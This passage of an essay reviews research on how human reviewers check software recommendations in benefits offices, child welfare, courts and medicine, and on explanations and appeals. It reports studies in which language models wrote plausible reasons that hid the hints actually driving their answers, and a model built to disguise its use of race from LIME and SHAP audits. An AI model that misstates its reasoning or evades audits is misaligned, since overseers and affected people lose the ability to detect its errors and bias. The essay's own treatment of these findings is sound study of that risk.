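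Participants showed some sign of automation bias, because they adjusted the model's estimates less than nearly identical ones from people. A lack of useful information is probably a more important explanation. If a student did far better than the nine facts suggested, participants could not have known it from those facts. They could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for an accurate prediction, so they had a reason to try, but they could not make up for the missing information by trying harder.

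The loss of accuracy was small, and professionals who knew American schools might have done better. The experiment still suggests a risk for offices that show reviewers only the data the software has already used. A caseworker who sees the tax record but not the dismissal letter can only guess which of the software's recommendations are wrong, and 95% of them are correct.

Broader research also suggests that review works badly when the software is better at the task than the reviewer. According to Wilson and colleagues, Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies found that people and AI together did significantly worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them improved results in creative tasks but worsened them in decision tasks. The combination did worse when the AI outperformed people and better when it did not.

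Comparing a person and software working together with whichever does better alone is a demanding test. An office that gives software to caseworkers who previously worked unaided may make fewer mistakes than before, even if the software alone would make fewer still. But the finding is consistent with how review works when the person is less accurate than the software. The reviewer sees many correct outputs that he could wrongly change and few wrong ones that he could correct, so he needs some way to tell which are wrong.

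### Information the software lacks

Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to send someone to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them software that used administrative records to score each report from 1 to 20. The software also marked some high-risk reports for "mandatory" investigation, although a worker could override this with a supervisor's approval.

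The county later discovered that a technical fault had caused the software to miscalculate some scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues could therefore compare the score each worker had seen with the one the worker should have seen. This gave them evidence about real decisions without their having to give workers false scores deliberately, which would have been unethical.

Workers sent 66% of the reports marked "mandatory" for investigation, but only 57% of those the software had marked by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those that should have scored higher for investigation, and about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores were then accepted for services, compared with 15% of the other families in this range. The social workers who visited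 the families therefore tended to agree with the call workers' concerns.

The difference between 66% and 57% shows that workers had some discernment, but not necessarily enough for their overrides to reduce errors. They rejected 43% of the mistaken "mandatory" labels and 34% of all "mandatory" labels. If a family should always be investigated when the software calculated the label correctly, these overrides would have reduced errors only if at least about two in five of the labels were mistaken. But that assumption is too strict, because the county did not expect workers to decide on the score alone. For example, a recent investigation might make a new one unnecessary even for a family with a high score.

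De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers had heard the call, could look up the family's records in a system that the fault had not affected, and had learned to make these decisions before the software arrived. New employees who have always worked with a score may not develop the same skill, but the researchers could not test this.

Extra information can mislead reviewers too. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, describes a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial. Some judges outperformed the algorithm. The researchers then gathered case-report details that the algorithm had not used, such as aggravating circumstances and where the defendant lived.

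These details helped explain the decisions of the more successful judges, who were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges also had access to facts that the algorithm lacked, but they were more likely to jail defendants with an address in another state, which was a poor guide to how a defendant would behave.

Other research reviewed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges can give too much weight to prominent facts. In a study by Kleinberg and colleagues, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They were particularly likely to release high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor. Reviewers with access to the whole file therefore need to know which facts predict the outcome. Otherwise, they may override correct outputs because a detail stood out.

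### What reviewers want

Reviewers may also have aims of their own. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the Joint Research Centre experiment that the EDPS cites. In the experiment, 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals earned more if they picked an applicant who had done well or paid back more.

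The fairer of the experiment's two systems ignored gender and nationality, while the other used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned those with the second that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals who decided without either system favoured women and Germans. The system that ignored gender removed the disadvantage for men but not the nationality bias. With the discriminatory system, choices shifted against women and Italians, despite the warning and the professionals' freedom to disagree.

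Yet participants did not follow either system closely. Even when a system gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Reviewers who ignore much of a system's advice can therefore still make decisions that reflect some of its bias, because they are more inclined to accept recommendations that match their own preferences.

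In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals asked for better guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Without these, reviewers have to set their own thresholds for overriding and don't find out whether those thresholds were good.

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, had more success in reducing a system's bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. For each vacancy, the system recommended 100 candidates from a database of CVs. The recruiter could look through or skip these recommendations, then search the database by hand and contact the people who seemed suitable. The search results did not show candidates' names, photos or gender.

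Kaya and Bogers measured fairness by dividing the rate at which women in the database were selected by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment. The ratio was 0.699 for the system's top candidates and 0.813 for the candidates contacted by recruiters who ignored its recommendations. Recruiters who looked at the recommendations first came closest to equal treatment, with a ratio of 0.854.

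The evidence that recruiters improved on the AI is stronger than the evidence that the AI improved on recruiters. Recruiters chose when to look at the recommendations, often based on a vacancy's industry or how difficult it seemed, so the gap between 0.813 and 0.854 may partly reflect different vacancies. Comparing candidates only within the vacancies where recruiters did look avoids this problem, and there the system's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, compared with 0.854 for the people recruiters contacted.

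The freedom to search probably helped, since the ratio was 0.791 among candidates whom recruiters contacted from the recommended list and 0.876 among those they later found by hand. A caseworker who can only approve or reject an output cannot add what the software overlooked. Equal selection rates don't show that recruiters chose better candidates, because the study did not record who was hired or how well they did the job.

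Reviewers' discretion can widen or narrow racial disparities. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of both. In Alex Albright's study of bail in Kentucky, judges were more likely to override the recommended default with harsher conditions when the defendant was Black than when a comparable defendant was white. In research by Cheng and colleagues on Allegheny County, call workers reduced the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated from 20% to 9%. An office can't assume that its reviewers will correct a system's bias unless it checks whether their overrides widen or narrow disparities.

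### Experts who hardly respond to the output

Some experts make much the same decisions whatever the software recommends. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of risk scores in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Some judges' decisions came with a score from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will miss court or commit another offence, and others did not. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they did not make significantly fewer or more errors about reoffending than judges who didn't see it.

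The judges could have agreed with the tool in 70% of cases without being influenced by it much, because they might have made most of those decisions anyway. The same caution applies to RisCanvi's 96.8% agreement rate, because nobody has published what the Catalan officials would have decided without the tool.

The trial tested whether software helps judges, and in this court it helped little. Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judges with the software alone. They found that its recommendations would have misclassified more defendants than the judges did and would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily often. Kleinberg and colleagues reached a more favourable view of algorithms with a different model, which in simulations could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. Whether a judge is a useful check therefore depends partly on which tool the court uses.

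Experts can come to rely on software less as they get used to it. In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the influence of risk scores on sentencing declined over time. Judges there also tended to be lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Some of this leniency may reflect a view about punishment rather than a mistaken prediction, since a judge can believe a young man is likely to reoffend and still think prison is wrong for him.

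Lee and colleagues ran a larger experiment at a selective American university, where admissions officers considered 19,545 applications with the help of a score from 1 to 10. The researchers built two similarly accurate models and randomly chose which model's score the officers would see for each applicant. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants, so whether officers saw the higher or lower score was random.

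Showing officers the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Officers also had essays, recommendation letters and the university's priorities to consider, and the university did not use score thresholds at any stage. Lee and colleagues conclude that arbitrary differences between the models had little effect on the officers' decisions.

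This is encouraging for applicants, but the result does not rule out a meaningful effect. The standard error of 0.33 percentage points implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Only about 4% of the applicants in this comparison got in, so an effect of 1.1 percentage points would have raised their chances by roughly a quarter. The scores also typically differed by only about one and a half points on the ten-point scale.

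The experiment could not test whether the officers made good decisions, because there is no agreed right answer about whom a university should admit. An officer who ignores a misleading score may also ignore an informative one. The result suggests that officers would not pass on many of the software's errors, but it gives no value for h or f, the terms used for the benefit office.

### Rare errors and limited time

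Reviewers also find it hard to catch rare errors. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a particular kind of object, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments suggested they had mostly become less willing to report an object, rather than less able to see it.

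In signal detection terms, people who rarely see a target raise their threshold for reporting one. This is sensible if all errors are equally harmful, since the caseworker in the table also does best when he overrides very little. It is dangerous if the rare error is missing a weapon in a suitcase or leaving a family without money for food. A manager who wants reviewers to catch more of these errors has to accept more false overrides or improve the reviewers' discernment.

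Better software can also make reviewers pay less attention. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment on recruiters in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found what he called "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. As e falls, the reviewer needs a higher ratio of h to f, but may try less hard to achieve it.

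Lack of time makes discernment even harder. Reviewers can use extra information only if they have time to find it, and De-Arteaga and colleagues list time to inspect records among the conditions that helped the call workers. The Danish recruiters' choices became fairer at each stage that demanded more thought. For vacancies where they looked at the recommendations, the ratio of women to men was 0.734 among the candidates they saw in a list, 0.783 among those whose details they opened, and 0.854 among those they contacted. This pattern doesn't prove that thinking longer caused the improvement, because the candidates at each stage also differed in other ways.

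Paying and supervising reviewers can encourage effort, but reviewers still need time and information. Participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment and in the Joint Research Centre's could earn more by being accurate, yet their overrides did not improve the results. Workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's permission to reject a "mandatory" label, but they still rejected a third of these labels.

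### Judging before seeing the output

Most offices show reviewers the software's output before asking them to confirm or change it. This order encourages anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or opinion one sees. Reviewers might consider the evidence with a more open mind if they had to write down their own view of an application before seeing the recommendation.

Agudo and colleagues tested this in two experiments modelled on how officials use RisCanvi. In the first, 150 people in Spain read about three criminal cases, with witness testimony that pointed clearly towards guilt or innocence. A fictional AI system rated the probability of guilt correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the last. Half the participants saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other half gave their judgement before seeing the rating.

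In the case the AI got wrong, 66.2% of those who judged it before seeing the AI's rating initially gave the right answer, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the rating first. This advantage largely disappeared once the first group also saw the rating and was asked to confirm or change it. 43.2% of them ended with the right answer, compared with 34.2% of those who had seen the rating from the start, and the difference was not statistically significant.

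Only 16.7% of participants accepted the AI's wrong rating, but about 45% chose "medium" probability of guilt. The AI's error made many people doubt evidence they could have interpreted correctly by themselves. An office that counted only outright agreement with wrong outputs would miss this effect.

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong. When the testimony pointed to innocence, participants who judged first put the probability of guilt at an average of 18.1 out of 100, compared with 28.2 among those who had already seen the AI's wrong rating. After both groups had seen the rating, however, only 31.3% of those who judged first and 29.5% of the others gave the right answer in all three cases. Judging first again improved people's initial opinions but not their final decisions.

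Seeing the AI's advice first sometimes helped when the advice was right. In the first experiment, 63.2% of the people who saw it first correctly judged both cases where it was right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged the cases before seeing it. The second experiment showed no significant difference in such cases, so it's unclear how much accuracy an office would lose by delaying good advice.

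Agudo and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that gave more support to having people decide before seeing the algorithm's output. In Green and Chen's experiment on pretrial risk, people were most accurate when they made a prediction both before and after seeing the algorithm's. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on choosing healthier meals, people who decided before seeing a wrong suggestion did better and followed it less, although some still followed it. The results may differ because the studies used different tasks and ways of recording answers.

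Agudo and colleagues propose letting the human decide first, using AI as a second opinion, and giving an independent person or committee the final decision when the two disagree. For a benefit office, the most useful part of this procedure may be the written first judgement. If a caseworker grants a benefit on his own reading and then changes his mind after seeing the software's recommendation, the file shows the change. The procedure could also preserve a good initial judgement that the caseworker would otherwise abandon, though the extra reviews would cost money.

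### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent is software that carries out a task in many steps, such as looking up records, writing to an employer and updating a file. Its supervisor may have to approve individual steps, often without knowing what the next will be. Suppose a caseworker receives 200 requests for approval in a day, two of them for harmful actions, and has a 40% chance of catching each harmful one. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one harmful action goes ahead is 84%. With a false override rate of 3%, he would also block about six harmless actions, which gives him a reason to become less strict. Some steps are harmful only in combination. An agent may have good reason to read an applicant's medical file and to email her former employer, but not to tell the employer what the file contains. A supervisor who sees each request separately could approve both.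 The city can reverse a wrongful refusal more easily than it can take back an email. Allegheny County's call workers and Sele and Chugunova's participants each judged one output at a time, so their results may be a poor guide to how well people can supervise agents.

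## Explanations for reviewers and for the people affected

Caseworkers and applicants need explanations for different purposes. A caseworker has to decide whether to override a recommendation, so an explanation helps if it makes him more suspicious of wrong recommendations than of correct ones. An applicant who has been refused needs to know which facts the refusal depends on, so that she can check them and work out what to send or say to get the decision changed.

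Reviewers and the people affected also know different things. The woman in the running example will see the mistake at once if her letter mentions wages from an employer who has since dismissed her. The caseworker may see nothing odd in the same line, because most people with wages in their tax record are still earning them.

### Four explanations of one refusal

Suppose the city's software gives each application a score from 0 to 100 and recommends a grant at 50 points or more. An average application, with recorded wages of €700 a month, scores 55. The software takes off two points for every €100 above that wage. The woman's tax record shows €1,900 a month, so she loses 24 points, while her rent and family size add 7. Her score is 55 − 24 + 7 = 38, and the software recommends refusing her application.

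| Kind of explanation | What it would show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution: how much each input moved the score | Recorded wages −24, rent and family size +7 | Whether the recorded wages are right |
| Counterfactual: the smallest change that would reverse the result | A grant if recorded wages were €1,300 | Other changes that would have the same effect |
| Similar past cases | Three applicants with similar wages, rent and families, all refused | Whether those three still had their jobs |
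| Statement of reasons | Income above the limit, according to the tax record | How much each fact counted |

Feature attribution is this simple only when a system adds up points. Suppose instead that the software takes off 20 points when a tax record shows wages and the applicant declares none. Neither fact lowers the score by itself, so it isn't obvious how to divide the 20 points between them. SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory, adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes. Whichever of the two facts comes second causes the whole loss, so each is assigned 10 of the 20 points. The caseworker would see that the woman's statement had lowered her score by 10 points, although the statement is true and the tax record is out of date. With 20 inputs there are about 2.4 quintillion orders, so for many models the software can only estimate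 the averages.

The counterfactual comes from the same arithmetic. The woman is 12 points short, which corresponds to €600 of monthly wages. Taken literally, the explanation means she should earn €600 less a month, but she no longer has a job and earns nothing. The explanation would be more useful if it named the tax record as the source of the wage figure, as the statement of reasons does.

Similar past cases can mislead the caseworker in another way. The software looks for past applicants whose records resemble the current applicant's, and most people with such records do have a job. The city may have been right to refuse all three past applicants, which makes the wrong recommendation for the current one look well supported.

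### Explanations that misdescribe the system

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the system reached its output. A system that adds up points can produce a faithful explanation by printing its sums. For a more complex model, separate software usually has to construct an explanation afterwards. LIME, a method from 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of an application, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula roughly describes how the model treats similar applications, but it can be wrong about the one the caseworker is reading.

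Suppliers could exploit this gap. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that used race to make predictions about real people, but switched to harmless inputs when it detected the artificial records that LIME and SHAP create. The explanations then mostly pointed to the harmless inputs. A city that relied on such explanations to check a supplier's software for discrimination could miss it.

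Language models can write fluent reasons for a recommendation, but those reasons may not describe what produced it. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in 2023 by giving models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints into questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may behave differently, but a deployer would have to test that.

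How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on how it is used. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that faithfulness is largely irrelevant when a person is deciding a single case, and that the explanation's value depends on whether it helps the person check the answer. If a language model writes that the woman earns too much, the caseworker can compare the claim with her dismissal letter, whether or not the model based its answer on her wages.

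Faithfulness matters more to someone examining the system as a whole. Suppose a model recommends refusing applicants partly because their names sound foreign, but always cites a real problem in the file. A caseworker who checked each reason would find it true, while applicants with other names and the same problems got their money. The written reasons would not reveal the bias, so an auditor would have to change the names on test applications and compare the results.

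### Experiments with reviewers

Several experiments published in 2021 found little sign that explanations make people more critical of a system's mistakes, though designers had expected them to. Across their experiments, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw how the model calculated its estimate, and others saw only the result. People who saw the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates. But they were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

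Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested people on judging the tone of reviews and answering logic questions from a law school entrance exam. They chose AI systems about as accurate as the participants, so that each could correct the other. People did better with AI than without it, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. In the experiment on meals by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, making people think first did more than simple explanations to stop them accepting wrong suggestions, but participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most.

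Explanations can mislead professionals too. Maia Jacobs and colleagues gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients with depression and asked them to choose a treatment, with or without an automated recommendation. The recommendations did not significantly improve their choices, as judged by a panel of experts. When a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose significantly worse than they had on their own.

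Later research is consistent with much of this. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of classification tasks with objective answers. People who had AI advice with explanations outperformed people with no support by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people who had AI advice alone by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If performance follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would beat one with advice alone about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

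Even this small advantage may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias based on weaknesses in its design and reporting. The advantage was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. Feature attributions had a small positive effect (0.11), whereas similar cases (0.07) and counterfactuals (−0.02) had no significant effect. But the three did not differ significantly from one another, so these results are no reason to prefer one kind of explanation.

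Averages can obscure useful designs. Two studies of dermatologists diagnosing melanoma got different results from adding explanations to AI advice. Both measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas that doctors recognised and the share of other cases that they correctly cleared. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found that AI advice raised balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations brought no significant further improvement, but it increased the doctors' trust and confidence. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with advice alone and 82.7% with explanations. With explanations, 34 of them did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

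Explanations can also both help and harm the same person. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to classify prices with an AI's help and gave some of them feature-based explanations. The researchers counted how often people abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong advice. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and this perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer such mistakes. But people who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both beliefs were associated with more of these mistakes.

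The experiment randomized only the explanations, so it is weaker evidence about the role of trust and responsibility. Still, it suggests that a caseworker might look less carefully at a recommendation with a neat list of reasons because he feels that somebody has already checked it.

### When checking costs less than starting again

A leading account of these mixed results is that explanations help when they make checking an answer easier than working it out from scratch. For example, finding a way through a large maze can take a long time, but it is easy to follow a marked path and see whether it crosses a wall.

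The time a caseworker needs to check a recommendation matters because most recommendations are correct. If 5% are wrong, he has to examine 20 applications on average to find one error. That would take ten hours if he decided each application from scratch in 30 minutes, but only 40 minutes if an explanation let him check each one reliably in two minutes. A feature attribution that took him half an hour to understand would save him no time, and he would probably accept the recommendation or ignore the attribution.

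*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2022) tested this account with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits was the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

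In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. This fits the account, since solving a small maze takes little more effort than checking a path through it.

When the researchers instead described the path in words (such as "left, up, right"), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people with no explanation, although the words contained the same information as the highlighting. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw this version. In another experiment, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could earn 50 cents for a correct answer than when they could earn one cent. People therefore seem to decide how closely to check partly by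 weighing the effort against the benefit, and aren't simply unable to resist a machine's advice.

Mazes are unusually easy to check, and a computer can draw attention to a wall only if it has the wall's location. If the city's software could have detected that the woman's tax record was out of date, it wouldn't have recommended refusing her. The blue path shows how quickly people reject an answer once its error is obvious, but real systems often can't make their own errors obvious.

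Fok and Weld found a similar pattern in 29 decision tasks from published experiments. In five of the tasks, explanations helped people verify the answer, and people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 others, explanations did not allow verification, and people and AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. In the remaining three, they did do better together, but also when people saw only the AI's answer and how confident it was. This evidence is suggestive, because Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the results were known.

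The account suggests that explanations should work better for public decisions that depend on facts a reviewer can check. A caseworker, for example, can find out whether someone has lost her job by reading a letter or telephoning the employer. A judge can't yet check whether a defendant will reoffend. Telling the judge that age and previous convictions raised the score may help him understand the prediction, but it doesn't show whether the prediction is right about this defendant.

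A failed check also may not reveal the right answer. If the marked path crosses a wall, there may still be another way through the maze. The caseworker who learns that the woman's wages have stopped must still check whether she has savings that would disqualify her.

### Learning from feedback

Reviewers may also need practice before explanations become useful. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 370 comparisons found that people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed those comparisons in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*. In a typical study, participants had one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice, and never learned whether their answers were right. By Berger and colleagues' count, only 10 of the 74 studies gave this feedback in any condition.

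When people had explanations but no feedback, people and the system together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations (95% credible interval 0.11 to 0.48). With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48 and so included zero. A plausible reason for the difference is that feedback lets people learn which explanations accompany wrong answers. For example, a caseworker who repeatedly found that refusals based on old tax records were wrong would start checking the date of the records first.

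The evidence is tentative because only 24 comparisons included both explanations and feedback. No study assigned feedback at random, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. Benefit offices also get much poorer feedback than participants in an experiment, because they usually learn of a wrongful refusal late, and only if the applicant objects.

### Written reasons from a language model

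Language models' explanations read more like a colleague's advice than a list of weights. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations on 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases from a description and at least one scan. Some worked without help. GPT-4, a model released in 2023, gave the others either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

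Radiologists who received the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct a model's errors.

Their figures on wrong diagnoses support that conclusion less. When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4% of cases) as with the standard output (30.6%). With the list of five, they followed a wrong first suggestion 80% of the time when its explanation was also wrong, and 63.3% when the explanation was correct.

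Part of the improvement may have come from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers, and it diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly instead of 15. The step-by-step group still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But they found no significant effect when they compared only the cases where every format was equally right or wrong. They note that this comparison drops the cases in which the model's help made a larger difference. A further experiment could separate the effect of the explanation from that of the diagnosis by giving every doctor the same diagnosis and varying only the reasons.

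### What affected people can do with an explanation

An explanation can satisfy applicants without giving them any control, just as a polite hearing can. To measure its effect on control, researchers have to give people a decision that contains an error and see whether they find the error, send the right evidence, and get the result changed. The experiments with reviewers don't measure this, because their participants were judging mazes, apartments or patients, not contesting decisions about themselves.

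In a study that the US Federal Trade Commission completed in 2012, 1,001 people reviewed their own credit reports with help from the researchers, and 26% found at least one error that could have affected their credit score. After they disputed the errors, 13% of all participants got a different score, and about 5% moved into a better risk category, which could have made borrowing cheaper. Affected people can thus find mistakes that no one else has noticed.

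These participants saw all the data in their reports and had someone to guide them. The study didn't test whether a shorter explanation, such as a list of the main reasons for a low score, would have been enough. A person whose letter gives only "insufficient credit history" as the reason may not realise that a lender has mixed up her file with somebody else's.

People without training can sometimes use an explanation to reject the answer it was meant to support. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025), people who weren't doctors interpreted radiology reports with an AI's help. In some tasks where both the AI and people working without it gave the wrong answer, people who saw the AI's explanation moved to the correct one. This supports showing applicants reasons they can examine, although the people in this study weren't trying to overturn a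 decision.

Seeing the inputs isn't always enough to contest a decision. In 2017 the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who was denied parole after COMPAS gave him a high risk score. He compared his form with other prisoners' and found that one answer was wrong and had probably raised his score. He couldn't show how much the error mattered, because the company treated the weights as a trade secret. A counterfactual showing his score with that answer corrected could have settled the question without revealing the other weights.

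Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, objects to relying on counterfactuals for public decisions. She argues that they help people get what they want but also give the state more power over how people live. Whoever chooses which change to mention steers the person towards it, and the person has to take the advice on trust because she can't see the reasoning. Pamuk imagines parents whose child the authorities have removed. If an algorithm advised them to move house or seek psychiatric treatment, they would feel they had to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them.

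Officials also tell parents what to do, but Pamuk points out that parents can question an official and argue their own case. She adds that counterfactuals place responsibility for a refusal on the applicant by implying that the applicant should change. This criticism fits the running example well, because the fault lies in the city's records and telling the woman to earn less conceals it.

Pamuk thinks publishing the model's technical details doesn't solve the problem, because few citizens can understand them and power would shift to private experts. She proposes that governments justify the system as a whole, in terms the public can understand, by explaining how it distributes benefits and burdens and which political standards it meets. The city might have to defend trusting tax records over applicants' statements, and say how many recently dismissed people it refuses as a result.

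This would help voters and campaigners dispute the rule, but the woman would still need an explanation of her own case to get her money. Pamuk's argument is philosophical, so it can't show how often counterfactuals change people's lives for the worse or how many people would use a general justification.

### Interpretable models and tested opaque ones

Some researchers think deployers should avoid most of these difficulties by using models simple enough to understand directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made this case in 2019 in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*. She argued that an explanation added to an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it.

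Rudin also disputed that simple models are necessarily less accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful categories such as age or income. Her main example was a set of rules that predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can check all the facts the rules use in a minute, and citizens can see that the rules count a person's sex and object if they think that is unfair.

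Interpretable models also help developers find mistakes before anyone uses the system. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The data made asthma look protective because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where many recovered. A hospital that treated asthma as a sign of low risk might have sent these patients home. The team could see and remove the pattern in an interpretable model, but they couldn't be sure of finding every pattern like it in a more accurate neural network.

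Defenders of opaque models reply that people often rely on things they can't explain. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades because they had evidence that it worked, even though they didn't know how. On this view, a hospital should demand careful tests of a model's accuracy on patients like its own, and a plausible account of the model's reasoning is a poor substitute. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued similarly in 2021 against relying on explanations of individual medical predictions.

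Experiments with reviewers support part of this reply. Seeing the exact workings of an interpretable model made Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants worse at catching its large mistakes. Fok and Weld report that studies comparing interpretable models with opaque models that are explained afterwards have found no significant difference in how well people decide. An interpretable model may therefore help developers, auditors and affected people without helping a busy caseworker make better decisions.

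But a test measures accuracy only on the cases it includes, and the city would miss its problem with dismissed workers if it checked the software's answers against the same outdated tax records. An applicant also can't learn from average accuracy whether the software is wrong about her. London's comparison works less well here, because a patient can usually refuse aspirin, but an applicant can't choose how the city decides.

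A deployer can compare an opaque model with an interpretable one by counting the errors that remain after reviewers and applicants have tried to correct them. Suppose the opaque model makes 400 errors in 10,000 decisions and the interpretable one makes 500. If reviewers and applicants together get 20% of the opaque model's errors corrected, 320 remain. If they get 40% of the interpretable model's errors corrected because they can see how it reached its decisions, 300 remain, and the less accurate model gives better results. At 30%, 350 would remain and the opaque model would be better. The deployer would also have to count the correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn.

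For a benefit with fixed legal conditions, the city may not need a complex model. The law specifies an income limit, and a program that compares wages with that limit can print the wage figure it used, with its date and source. The choice is harder when software has to interpret medical scans or long letters, because a short set of rules may miss too much.

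## Challenging a decision after it is made

When the woman in the running example gets her refusal letter, she can point out that she no longer has the job, which nobody at the city has done. To get the money, she has to learn of the decision, find out that software was used in it, get the reasons and object in time. Somebody who can decide the case afresh then has to hear her, and the city has to pay. Any of these steps can fail. The next person with an outdated tax record benefits only if the city also corrects what caused the mistake.

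### From the letter to the remedy

Some people learn of a decision too late to appeal, as did many of the people Michigan accused of unemployment fraud. An office makes its own work easier by counting the deadline from the day it sends a letter, but this puts anyone who has moved at a disadvantage.

Someone who doesn't know that software was involved may look for the wrong mistake. The woman might assume that a caseworker misread her form and send the same form again. The 2026 paper *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* points out that a decision can be harder to challenge when a human makes it in the end, because the person challenging it also has to understand how that human used the software's recommendation. If the woman proved that the tax record was out of date, the city could reply that the caseworker had other reasons for the decision.

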